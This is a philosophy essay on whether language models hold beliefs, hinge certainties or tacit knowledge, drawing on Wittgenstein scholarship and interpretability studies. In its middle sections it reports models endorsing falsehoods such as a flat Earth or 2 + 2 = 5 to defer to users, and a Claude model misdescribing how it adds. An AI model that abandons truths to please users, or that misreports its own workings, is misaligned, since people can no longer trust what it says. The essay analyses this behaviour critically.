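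Duncan Pritchard thinks that hinges do have content. He agrees with Moyal-Sharrock that hinges are not objects of knowledge, but their joint book, *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, records that the two differ on whether our basic certainties are propositional. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Pritchard's view as non-propositional, which is hard to reconcile with this.) For Pritchard, a hinge is a commitment that can't be rationally evaluated, because people can evaluate anything only against a background of such commitments. He doesn't count it as a belief, because no evidence led to it and none would change it.

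Wright is more willing to call hinges rational. He begins with a fault in Moore's proof. Moore's experience supports "here is a hand" only if he already assumes that it comes from material objects, whose existence he set out to prove. Every inquiry rests on some presupposition like this. Someone who refused to make any could not think at all, so, Wright argues, a rational person is entitled to trust them without first gathering evidence for them. Pritchard and others object that this shows only that the trust is useful. A sceptic can agree that we have to trust our senses to get anything done and still ask what reason we have to think they are reliable.

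Coliva (2020), in *In Quest of a Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology*, uses "hinge epistemology" for the whole family of theories that give hinges a central place in explaining justification. In her own account, hinges are judgments that also serve as norms, and without them there would be no practice of giving evidence. To count a glance at a hand as evidence that a hand is there, one must accept that there are physical objects, much as a chess player must accept how the bishop moves. Moyal-Sharrock (2013), in *On Coliva's Judgmental Hinges*, praises Coliva for not treating this certainty as a kind of knowledge, but thinks she is wrong to regard hinges as judgments.

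John Searle reached a similar view by studying meaning. In *Intentionality* (1983), he argues that people can understand sentences and form beliefs only if they have what he calls the Background, a set of capacities that don't themselves represent anything. One of his examples is the word "cut". If someone asks you to cut the cake and you run a lawnmower over it, you have misunderstood her, but no dictionary definition of "cut" rules this out. People rely instead on their familiarity with cakes, knives and lawns. Searle's view is closer to Moyal-Sharrock's than to Pritchard's, since no one can assert or deny a capacity.

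### What each reading asks of a model

People rarely write their certainties down, but much of what they write depends on them. Wittgenstein says that the chemist Lavoisier learned a picture of the world as a child and didn't mention it in his research because the research rested on it. A detective story may clear a suspect because he was in Edinburgh at nine o'clock, without adding that he couldn't also have been in London. A network that didn't account for this would predict the next chapter badly. Similarly, an assistant helping the bereaved user to answer her colleague doesn't suggest that she ask her dead father what to say.

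Wittgenstein thinks that children pick up some certainties without being taught them. A child who hears that somebody climbed a mountain many years ago also accepts that the mountain has been there for a long time. Nobody teaches her this separately, and the question never comes up. A network trained on thousands of accounts of climbs could well end up in a similar position.

On Moyal-Sharrock's reading, a model needs only to proceed in the right way to have a hinge certainty. An engineer who searched its weights for a representation of "the dead do not answer letters" and found nothing would have no reason to conclude that the certainty was missing. Defenders of the practice-only view could therefore say that models get their deepest certainties just as people do, without believing them. But this argument applies only to hinges. That Paris is the capital of France is not a hinge for most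 people, who can look it up and could conceivably be wrong about it, so the argument doesn't show that models lack a belief about it.

Pritchard's reading requires more, namely a state with content that neither evidence nor argument would dislodge. Wright's entitlement belongs to an agent that would be paralysed without it, so the agent must be trying to find things out. A bare network doesn't seem to be doing that, but an assistant that searches the web to settle a question arguably is. For Coliva, the system would have to take part in giving and weighing evidence. Whether models can do this depends on the dispute about whether they take part in practices or only produce moves that people can assess.

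A network can also write a ghost story in which the father does answer the letter, so we should look for any of these certainties in what the Assistant does when nobody has asked it for fiction.

### Certainty without a body

The obvious objection is that a language model has neither a body nor the kind of life these certainties grow out of. Moyal-Sharrock's best example, the woman who doesn't walk into walls, has no counterpart in a system that produces text. *Asymmetric Communication* stresses that for Wittgenstein, language-games belong to a form of life, the shared patterns of activity and response that make what people say intelligible.

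Hubert Dreyfus pressed a version of this objection against artificial intelligence for decades. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that people cope skilfully with chairs, doors and other people without consulting a list of facts about them, and that no such list would be enough for a machine. Adults know how far to stand from a colleague or a close friend, though few could give the distances. He was criticising programs that worked by explicit rules, so that part of his criticism does not apply to language models. But he and his brother Stuart argued in 1988 that even a neural network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and desires and had a human-like body.

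Current models are evidence against the Dreyfus brothers' stronger claim, at least where text is concerned. They apply what they have learned to new letters, proofs and travel plans in ways that people usually find sensible, without having a body or bodily needs. A defender of Dreyfus could reply that the models acquired our sense of similarity from the writing of people who had both. That may be right, but then a system can acquire some of the effects of having a body from text.

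Another reply is that some certainties belong to linguistic practice. Moyal-Sharrock sorts hinges into linguistic, personal, local and universal. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard class "2 + 2 = 4" and "a rod has a length" as conventions of language, while others, such as the certainty that babies can't feed themselves, are natural or come from upbringing and repeated exposure. A model can take part in the use of number words as fully as in anything else. Moyal-Sharrock's example of a personal hinge is more promising than the one about walls. She is certain that she speaks French and doesn't have to hear herself speak it to check. An assistant that gets a question in French answers in French without first checking whether it can.

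The objection that a language model has no body rules out "I have a body" as one of the model's certainties, and it makes it doubtful that the model has the certainties people absorb by handling things. The objection doesn't apply to arithmetic, so if a model had no certainties there either, its lack of a body wouldn't be the explanation.

### Arguing models out of basic facts

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, argued with models to find out whether there was anything they would not give up. They chose five false claims: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was a fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. They reasoned that a system with a stable picture of the world would treat the falsity of each claim as non-negotiable, and would reject a clever argument rather than accept its conclusion.

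They tested eight models released by October 2025, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. These included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In February 2026 they tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The pressure came in four forms. In some messages, the user appealed to friendship and asked the model to trust them over what it had learned. In others, the user argued that a system that gets everything from data can't check the data, and so has no right to be certain of anything. In a third group, the user held the model to its earlier concessions, and in the last, the user criticised how it argued rather than what it said. Sokol and colleagues note that some of these arguments are quite reasonable, and say they wanted to know whether any claims could withstand a good argument.

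A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment, for instance by putting the chances at 50–50. Discussing the claim or treating it as a hypothesis didn't count. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times, in a new chat each time, and recorded a failure if the model gave way in any run.

All eight older models failed, and the appeals to trust were enough to make them give way. The newer ones varied widely. GPT-5 mini gave up all five truths. In the scripted conversations, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up none. GPT-5.2 said it could adopt a flat Earth as a premise for the conversation but couldn't affirm it as fact. Opus 4.6 pointed out that the user was working up from small concessions to large ones, and Sonnet 4.5 ended the conversation. In 12 of the 19 cases in which a weaker model gave way, the request to trust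 the user's judgment was the first thing that worked.

Sokol and colleagues then pressed the resistant models with more philosophical argument, and after that criticised how the models were arguing. They report that every one of these models eventually gave way. In a separate trial, they gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality before arguing with it about the Moon landing. After a long exchange, it said that it had no justified degree of belief in the landing and that, if forced to give a number, it would say 50 per cent.

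The paper's main text says that Gemini 3 Pro resisted personal appeals altogether, but in one transcript the model responds to such an appeal by saying that evolution is false, then retracts the claim when pushed again.

The paper also gives two figures for the length of the conversations, and they measure different things. The models tested in autumn 2025 kept their position for 3 to 8 turns before they first yielded. The script used in February 2026 was twenty turns long, because Sokol and colleagues had extended it from a maximum of 14 when newer models took longer to yield. One passage says that all twenty turns always ran, but another says that a conversation could stop as soon as the model yielded. Gemini's change of position on evolution shows that at least some conversations continued past that point.

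The rule that one failure in five runs is enough makes the results look worse than a single conversation would. If a model gives way in a tenth of conversations, and the runs are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If it gives way in a fifth of conversations, the chance is about 67 per cent. Sokol and colleagues defend the rule by saying that a user has one conversation, not an average of several, but that seems a better reason to report how often a single conversation fails. They acknowledge that the rule shows whether a failure happens at all and doesn't estimate a rate. They also used a setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, so the five runs may not have been very independent.

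### What giving way shows

Sokol and colleagues conclude from these results that all the models lack core beliefs and that their worldview is "argument all the way down". They suspect that the newer models are more stubborn because they were trained to stand by well-established facts. They admit that behaviour alone can't distinguish this from a real change in how the models hold those facts.

Only some of the five truths are good candidates for hinges. Wittgenstein distinguishes a mistake from a denial that would make someone seem demented, as Moore would have seemed to his friends if he had denied that he had hands. A tourist who thinks that Barcelona is the capital of Spain has only made a mistake, which a map can correct. Many people reject evolution and still live normal lives. The sum is a much better test, because it is hard to imagine a person sincerely doubting it, and GPT-5 mini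 gave that up too.

Sokol and colleagues say that people protect such truths under pressure, but they didn't run the conversations with people. Most adults would very likely refuse to say that 2 + 2 = 5 unless they had a reason to play along. Their responses to the harder philosophical arguments are less predictable. First-year philosophy students regularly leave a class on Descartes saying that they can't be sure they aren't dreaming. Pritchard compares the feeling to vertigo at the top of a tower, which people can have while knowing that they are safe. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people who heard everyone else in the room misjudge the length of a line repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, though the right answer was in plain view.

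Asch's participants often gave answers they knew were wrong, and the models may have done the same. A carer may agree with a man who has dementia that his late wife is out at the shops, while still believing that she is dead. Post-training gives an assistant something like a motive, or at least a trained tendency, to agree with a user who badly wants agreement. The success of the appeals to trust fits this explanation well. One of DeepSeek's models agreed to work within the user's perspective and added that its replies would be commitments within the dialogue, not claims about the world outside it. The paper presents this as a case of giving way, although its definition of giving way excludes hypotheticals. When Gemini 3 Pro withdrew its denial of evolution, it said that it had been trying to go along with the user's framework.

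Deference doesn't explain everything. GPT-5.2 argued from stated premises to a 50 per cent probability that the Moon landing happened, though only when it was given a more agreeable personality. Sokol and colleagues think that if a change of personality can remove a model's resistance, the resistance never reflected a stable view of the world. Someone who thinks that beliefs belong to characters could reply that the new personality was a different character, with less firm beliefs about history. The trial covered only one model and one claim.

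It is also odd that so little went wrong after a model gave in. Sokol and colleagues hold that core truths support the rest of our beliefs, so that giving one up would make learning and reasoning impossible. GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, then fluently described horizons and a lamp-like sun. If it had abandoned a truth on which everything else depended, more should have gone wrong. Either little else in the model depended on that truth, which is roughly what Sokol and colleagues think, or the model hadn't abandoned it and was responding as it would to anyone who asked for a story.

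For Moyal-Sharrock, a conversation of this kind could hardly put a hinge in doubt. Wittgenstein describes a man who says he doubts that his hands exist and keeps inspecting them from all sides. We might say that he behaves like someone in doubt, but we wouldn't be sure whether to call it doubting. The sceptic who says that nothing is certain relies on the meanings of his own words. GPT-5.2 did the same when it reasoned its way to suspending judgment about the Moon, since it used "evidence" and "therefore" in the ordinary way and kept track of who had claimed what. On this reading, its most basic certainties survived the argument because its reasoning depended on them.

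If fluent speech is enough to show certainty, as this defence holds, then every competent model has it and no conversation could show otherwise. Moyal-Sharrock's own account suggests a stricter test, because she locates certainty in what people do. When a model says "the Earth is flat" under pressure, a user can ask it later in the same conversation to estimate how long a flight from Sydney to Santiago will take. If its answer fits a globe, the flat-Earth statement had little effect on what the model does.

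## Tacit knowledge between skill and belief

English speakers write "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" and notice at once if somebody writes "is" instead. Few could state the rule they follow, which makes the verb agree with the subject, "keys", rather than with "cabinet", the noun nearest the verb. Their grasp of grammar seems to be more than a knack, since it extends systematically to sentences nobody has written before. But it is unlike the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which they can state whenever someone asks. Philosophers call such a grasp tacit knowledge, and many deny that it consists of beliefs.

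Language models have also picked up the rule that verbs agree with their subjects in number. Millière and Buckner describe the usual test, which gives a model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Modern models do well on such tests for a wide range of constructions. To check for shortcuts, researchers trained some models only on text in which every subject stood next to its verb. These models still made verbs agree with distant subjects in new sentences. In another experiment, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations. The model got worse at agreement, so it had been using that information.

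### Report and inference

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls states that help to produce beliefs without being beliefs "subdoxastic", roughly "below belief". For example, someone who hears a new sentence may believe that it is grammatical without being able to say how she decided, and whatever stores her grammar is subdoxastic. Other examples come from perception. Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of dots, one to each eye. When he shifted part of one copy sideways, people saw that part in front of the rest or behind it, but had no idea why. E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one with her pupils enlarged. The men found her more attractive in that one, but they generally couldn't find any difference between the pictures.

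Stich thinks two things set beliefs apart from states like tacit knowledge of grammar. People can ordinarily report their beliefs, but nobody assents to the rules of their own grammar when they hear them stated. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can combine with others to lead to almost any further belief.

Stich's example involves Noam Chomsky, the linguist who argued that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar. Suppose a woman believes that if English has a certain rule *r*, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believes that English has *r*, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if *r* is merely stored in the mechanism with which she understands speech, she won't draw that conclusion, even though the mechanism uses the rule whenever she listens to someone. Stich doubts that speakers store rules one by one, and assumes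 it only for the example.

Gilbert Harman's view leaves no room for this middle category. He holds that perception is inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina, and that inferences start from beliefs, so retinal stimulations are beliefs too. By the same reasoning, every activation that feeds a later step in a network would be a belief, and no experiment would be needed to establish the belief view. Stich accepts that perception may well involve inference, but rejects the principle that only beliefs can take part in it. His position seems better, because if we called retinal stimulations beliefs, we would need another word for the states that people can report and reason from freely.

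A person can be able to report a state without being disposed to draw inferences from it. A post on The Brains Blog with the same title as Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who is ready to judge that *r* and believes that if *r*, Chomsky is mistaken, but who isn't disposed to conclude that he is. According to the post, this is irrational, and a state that commits her to an inference must be a belief, whether or not she makes the inference.

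That is plausible for people, because someone who sincerely judges that *r* is normally expressing what she has in mind. But a language model can state the rule of agreement because its training text includes grammar books, and it could state the rule just as well if its verbs agreed for some other reason. So its statement is good evidence that it has stored what grammar books contain, but poor evidence about what guides its verbs. Similarly, a linguist who has studied English agreement believes the rule and also has whatever makes her own verbs agree, and the two may be largely unrelated.

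### One cause behind many performances

Budding explains a difficulty that the philosopher W. V. Quine raised for Chomsky. Many different sets of rules can fit the same speech, and if a speaker can't state any of them, it is unclear what makes it true that she uses one set and not another. Gareth Evans and Martin Davies answered that these sets can still imply different things about what causes the speech.

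Suppose a toy language has three names, Anna, Ben and Carla, and three predicates, "sings", "swims" and "sleeps", which combine into nine sentences. Lena has memorised a phrasebook with an entry for each sentence. Omar has learned the six words and a rule for combining them. Both give the right meaning for every sentence, so we can't tell from their answers which of them we are talking to.

With *n* names and *m* predicates, Lena needs *n* × *m* entries, while Omar needs *n* + *m* words and his rule. With ten of each, Lena needs 100 items and Omar needs 21.

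Davies's main requirement, which he calls causal systematicity, is that where several performances share a pattern, a single component should help to cause all of them. Omar meets it because one state of his, concerning the name "Anna", helps to produce his understanding of "Anna sings", "Anna swims" and "Anna sleeps". If a blow to the head makes him take "Anna" as a name for Ben, he will misunderstand all three sentences and still get the other six right. Similar damage to one of Lena's entries would make her misunderstand one sentence. They also learn differently. Once Omar has worked out from "Dora sings" that Dora is a name, he understands "Dora swims" without help, but Lena has to add another entry.

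The shared component also has to be specific to the pattern. Lena and Omar both need their hearing to understand spoken sentences about Anna, but they need it for every other spoken sentence too, so it doesn't count as tacit knowledge of "Anna". A component that counts has to affect only the sentences about Anna.

Davies's requirement does not mention report or general inference, so Omar's state could be a belief as well. Like Stich, Evans distinguished tacit knowledge from belief by how widely each can be used. People use tacit knowledge in particular circumstances, such as forming sentences, but can use a belief in many more.

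### Whether a network can meet the requirement

Davies sets two further conditions. First, we must be able to describe the inputs and outputs as meaning something, which is easy for a system that takes in and produces words. Second, inputs with the same meaning must share some physical property that sends them to the same component. In Omar's case, that property is the sound of "Anna".

Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations failed the last condition. Such a network represents coffee by a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern for "drinking coffee" differs from the one for "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee have nothing in common, there is no guarantee that the same component processes them all.

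Budding replies that this standard is too strict for a language model. She requires only that inputs with similar meanings lie close together in the network's vector space, where each input is a long list of numbers. She credits this to the embedding layer, which converts each word into such a list, and argues that the network then processes nearby inputs similarly. Her main evidence is the editing experiment by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early model. When they changed where the network located the Eiffel Tower, its answers to paraphrased questions about the tower usually changed too, while unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. Omar's mistakes after the blow to his head follow the same pattern.

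The weakest step in Budding's argument is the inference from nearby vectors to shared processing. Millière and Buckner note that a token's vector starts out generic and acquires its context over the following layers. That helps Budding with Davies's example, since "coffee" enters the network with the same generic vector in both phrases. It doesn't help with paraphrases. "The Eiffel Tower" and "the iron landmark built for the 1889 exhibition" have few words in common, so if the network brings them close together, it does so in later layers. Budding set out to show that those layers work systematically, so the argument can't assume that they do.

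Similar vectors can also represent things that the network needs to treat differently. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate, both landmarks that tourists photograph, are likely to have similar ones. If the network relied on this similarity alone, it should regularly confuse their locations. It doesn't, so it must also use finer differences between them.

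The argument depends on the editing experiments, which Budding herself calls preliminary evidence. An edit that spreads to paraphrases shows that one component can control all those answers afterwards, but not that it controlled them before. Similarly, a large sign could send every visitor to room 5 even if each had previously followed directions in a separate letter. Budding also reports that when Hase and colleagues repeated the work, edits in other places were about as effective as edits where tracing had located the fact. Erasing information, as in the experiment on singular and plural, gives better evidence of what a network was already using, provided that the erasure damages nothing else. So far, the case for tacit knowledge of agreement looks stronger than the case for tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is.

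"Tacit" is also ambiguous. Budding mostly uses it for knowledge that an observer, such as an engineer, has to uncover by interpreting a system rather than reading it off directly. Stich asks whether the *holder* can report the knowledge. A model's state about Paris may be tacit to the engineer even though the model answers "Paris" when asked and uses the fact to plan a rail trip. Such a state would meet Davies's criteria and still look much more like a belief than like a speaker's grammar. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge in her sense amounts to anything stronger, so a defender of the belief view can accept her whole argument.

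Condolences fit the idea of a subdoxastic state better. Suppose researchers found one component that made a model's replies to bereaved people warmer, and turning it down left the model's birthday cards unchanged. The component would be a common cause of the right sort, but it would be hard to say what the model believed by having it. Stich thinks we refuse to call such states beliefs partly because no sentence seems right to complete "she believes that ...".

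### Knowledge of tasks and knowledge of the world

A component can underlie many correct answers without representing what those answers are about. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it said eight times out of ten that the cube on the sphere was easier. Someone who pictured the objects would have seen that the two questions were the same. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have recognised the task as a comparison of two phrases and judged how plausible each was from patterns in text, a method that works less well for rarer phrases.

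They call what GPT-4 showed *instrumental knowledge*, which a system has by having certain abilities. For a language model, the central ability is inferring the task from a text and predicting the next words accordingly. *Worldly knowledge* requires a world model, an internal structure that preserves the causal and other relations between real things. A person with such a model of balls and boxes can use it to work out what will fall. Machine translation is their example of instrumental knowledge with little or no worldly knowledge, because a system might learn which phrases correspond in two languages without representing anything the phrases describe.

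Yildirim and Paul define instrumental knowledge as knowledge of true propositions, so it is not simply Ryle's know-how. A system shows it by producing the right proposition in response to a prompt, given its wider abilities. Crediting GPT-4 with such knowledge seems generous in this case because, if different words can express one proposition, it both affirmed and denied that the round thing goes more easily on top. It is more natural to say that GPT-4 had an ability that worked for one wording. The model dates from 2023, and one pair of questions can't show how often the problem arises even for that model.

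Yildirim and Paul expect most models to have some worldly knowledge, but only as much as their training tasks reward. A network can compress its training text by recovering how the world works, but there are many other ways to compress it, and detailed world models take a lot of resources. A rough model is often enough, as when somebody sees which way a spilled drink will run without working out its exact path. They also cite a comparison between how similar colours look to people and how similar the representations of colour words are inside language models. The correlation was only about 0.2, though they expected larger models to do better.

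Having a world model is different from having beliefs. A waiter with a full tray has an excellent sense of how glasses slide, but he can't put it into words or use it to reason about much else. By Stich's standards, this makes his model of the glasses subdoxastic, unlike his belief that one of them is about to fall. A network's world model could be subdoxastic too.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known search for a world model used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and they flip any line of the opponent's discs trapped between two of their own to their own colour. Li and colleagues, whose experiment Yildirim and Paul describe, trained a small network called Othello-GPT on more than a million examples from randomly played games. The network received only sequences of moves, not the board. It learned to make legal moves reliably,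 and the researchers could tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. When they changed the activations to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to fit that position.

Altering Othello-GPT's internal board matters more than reading it, because the alteration shows that the model used the board. The board has content in a fairly strong sense because it corresponds to the real position and guides the model's moves. Othello is an unusually easy case, though. Each of its sixty-four squares can have its own token, and a million examples cover such a small domain densely, whereas nobody could list in advance everything that ordinary writing is about.

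Researchers later examined how the network computes the board position and found many local rules but no single coherent model of the game. One such rule might mark a particular square as flipped whenever a disc has just landed beside it and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. A person who knows Othello applies one flipping rule to every line on the board.

Both findings can be right, because Davies's requirement applies to one pattern at a time. When certain moves depend on the colour of a certain square, they share one internal state as a cause, and changing that state changes them. But the network may have no common cause for the pattern described by the general rule for flipping discs. It would then be closer to Lena, with separate entries for separate groups of cases. On this reading, Othello-GPT tacitly knows where the discs are but only conforms to the rule for flipping them.

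A network made of local rules might still have beliefs, since human beliefs about distance also come from a mixed collection of cues. Stich mentions perspective, size, surface texture, edges, overlap, shading and the difference between the two eyes' images, and some of these still work when others are missing. People who rely on these cues still believe that the bus is nearer than the church. Othello-GPT falls short of belief because it uses its board state only to predict the next move. Someone who believes that a corner square is black can also tell a friend, bet on the game, or conclude that her opponent has been careless.

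### How a model adds

People can ask Claude how it adds, whereas they can't ask Othello-GPT how it plays. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced the computation inside a Claude model as it added two numbers, and found that it used parallel routes. One estimated the sum, and another worked out the last digit. Together these can give an exact result. For 36 + 59, if the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, and 6 and 9 together require a final 5, the answer must be 95. Yet when asked how it had reached its answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the units, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

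The model can add, and its ability has the kind of structure that Davies requires for tacit knowledge. A component that handles a 6 and a 9 in the units column can be used for 36 + 59, 16 + 79 and any other sum with those final digits. It could therefore count as tacit knowledge of a simple arithmetical fact, even though the component doesn't appear in the model's explanation of how it adds.

The case is also a problem for a simple version of intellectualism. The model can state and explain the proposition that carrying is a way to add, so perhaps it knows it. But that proposition did not guide the addition. An intellectualist has to find another proposition that did, and the model's own account doesn't help. When a model writes out the working digit by digit, however, the schoolbook method may really produce the answer, because the model computes each digit from text that includes the digits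 already written.

Hess's men couldn't say why they preferred one photograph, while Claude gave a fluent explanation that was wrong. People also give wrong explanations for what they do. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason.

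Claude's explanation was more likely the standard answer to a familiar request than a lie. People who explain a sum nearly always describe carrying, and the tracing gives no sign that the model believed it had used a different method. The practice-only view accounts for this very well, because explaining one's arithmetic is a practice that the model can follow without any information about its own workings.

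That doesn't settle whether the model believes that 36 + 59 = 95. A speaker's belief that a sentence is grammatical comes from a mechanism she can't describe, and it is still a belief. So the mixed view need not assign beliefs to one subject, such as geography, and skills to another, such as condolences. The model could believe the sum, have only tacit knowledge of how to reach it, and explain it by rote. Whether it believes the sum depends on what else it can do with it, such as spotting the mistake in a bill that lists items at £36 and £59 and a total of £105.

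## How facts and procedures are learned and stored

A language model learns what the capital of France is and how to add 36 and 59 through the same training procedure, and stores both in the same set of parameters. But it may learn them from different kinds of text or use different parts of the network for them. If a model could lose its facts and keep its skills, that would seem to support the practice-only view.

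The amnesic patient H.M. is a human case of this kind. Brenda Milner, who tested him, recalled in a 2013 abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) that he learned mirror tracing at a normal rate, but on the last trial didn't know he had ever done the task before.

### What a dissociation shows

Psychologists call this pattern a dissociation, because the damage impaired one ability and spared another. Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010) recounts Hans-Lukas Teuber's 1955 explanation of why a single dissociation proves little. Someone with damage to the temporal lobes may have trouble telling things apart by sight but not by touch. Those lobes may serve only sight, or they may serve both senses, with sight failing first because it needs more from them. Teuber therefore wanted a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who had trouble with touch but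 not with sight. Two such patients form a double dissociation. In H.M.'s case, the second patient would be someone who remembered the mirror-tracing sessions but didn't improve at the task.

Which scores we compare also matters. Suppose Ann gets 90 per cent on a test of faces and 70 on a test of words, while Bill gets 20 and 40. Ann does worse on words than on faces, and Bill does the reverse, but Ann beats Bill on both tests, so they may have lost different amounts of one resource that both tests need. If Bill had scored 80 on words, he would beat Ann on words while she beat him on faces. A single resource could not explain that if having more of it never lowers a score. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves a general version of this result.

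Even then, separate modules are only one possible explanation. Davies thinks psychologists who infer them are choosing the best explanation available, as other scientists do, rather than applying a special rule of logic. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater also rejects such a rule, but he points out that even a single dissociation can be informative if whole classes of model can't reproduce it.

For example, a patient known as KT could read regular words and invented words perfectly, but only 47 per cent of irregular words such as "pint", which break the usual rules of pronunciation. Another patient, WB, could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many psychologists concluded that people have a set of pronunciation rules and a separate store of known words. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), describes neural networks that use one set of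 connections for all words. When he damaged them, they made mistakes like KT's but not like WB's. During training, "tint" and "dint" strengthen the same connections, so it takes a lot of damage to lose them, whereas "pint" gets little support from other words. Frequent words are also harder to lose than rare ones.

A fact about a capital city is like an irregular word, since no rule predicts a capital from its country's name. So if damage to a model removes its recall of capitals but leaves its logic intact, the model shows the same pattern as KT. A single network can produce that pattern without storing facts and skills separately.

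### Tracing answers to training text

Bullinaria's reading network also shows how we might find out where an ability came from. When he gave a partly trained network extra practice on "dint", it got better at "tint". Practice on "pint" made it worse at "tint", and practice on "comb" had little effect.

Influence functions estimate effects like these in much larger models. The direct method would be to remove one document from the training text, train the model again and compare the results, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. Researchers instead estimate how the trained model would change if a document *x* counted slightly more:

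influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ is the model's parameters, L(x, θ) is its prediction error on the document, and f(θ) is the logarithm of the probability it gives to a particular answer. ∇ is the slope with respect to each parameter. The last term gives the direction in which the document pushes the parameters. H describes how sharply the error on the whole training text curves around the current parameters, so H⁻¹ shrinks any push that would worsen many other predictions. The first term gives the effect of the remaining push on the answer.

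In a model with a single parameter, if the document's slope is −0.2, the curvature is 4 and the answer's slope is 2, the influence is −2 × ¼ × (−0.2) = 0.1. Giving the document more weight would therefore make the answer more likely. A real model has billions of parameters, so researchers can only approximate H.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question asked when the Beinecke Library opened. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

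Ruis and colleagues then searched the 500 most influential documents for each answer. They found the answers to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger model, whose questions were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, they found very few answers for the smaller model and none for the larger. (They report 7.4 per cent for the smaller model but also say they found only two answers, which would be 5 per cent of the forty questions.)

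Ruis and colleagues found that a document's influence on one factual answer usually didn't predict its influence on another. For reasoning, in three of the four combinations of model and task, a document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same kind, such as other slope problems. Many of the influential documents showed how to do the calculation. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included at least one that gave the method as an equation or computer code. They also tried questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and these mostly didn't share influential documents.

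Five million documents are a small sample of the pretraining text. As Ruis and colleagues acknowledge, the models might have relied on rare documents that contained the answers but weren't in the sample. They think this unlikely, partly because the sample contained steps of the answers to 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and the documents containing those steps weren't among the most influential. This evidence is weaker for slopes and equations, where they found only three such steps. They also left out the effects of post-training.

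An intellectualist could welcome the result, since "procedural knowledge" here need not mean Ryle's know-how. A textbook that gives the slope as (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁) states a proposition about how to find a slope. Some documents teach a method by stating it like this, while others only work through an example. The factual results also give the belief view some support. The answers often appeared in documents in other languages, such as Spanish or Portuguese. If a Portuguese sentence about a library makes the right answer to an English question more likely, the model has learned something from it that doesn't depend on its wording.

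### Where a fact is stored

Researchers have also looked for facts inside the network. Nearly all language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Geva and colleagues argued in 2021 that the feed-forward layers work as a memory made of keys and values. Each key responds to a pattern in the text, and its value makes certain next words more likely.

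Before Meng and colleagues edited where a network located the Eiffel Tower, they tried to find where it stored such facts. They garbled its representation of a sentence's subject so that it no longer completed the sentence correctly, then restored the original activations one place at a time to see where the right completion came back. The feed-forward layers in the middle of the network mattered most. But Hase and colleagues' edits elsewhere in the network showed that we can't work out where to change an answer from where it can be restored. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, also found memorised text hard to locate and think it is probably spread widely through the weights.

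A network also has limited room for facts. *KARLA* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which would give a model with 7 billion parameters less than two gigabytes. The network can't store everything in its training text, and it does worse on rarely mentioned people and places.

### Facts that run one way

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but usually failed when asked to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. They called this the reversal curse, meaning that a model trained on "A is B" may fail to learn "B is A". The problem would not be noticeable with a fact like "the capital of France is Paris", because people write it equally often in either order.

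*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the terms in "A is B" can make a true sentence false, as when "a robin is a bird" becomes "a bird is a robin". A fair test of the reversal curse trains a model on a relation such as "A is the mother of B" and then asks for A using the correct inverse, "B is the child of".

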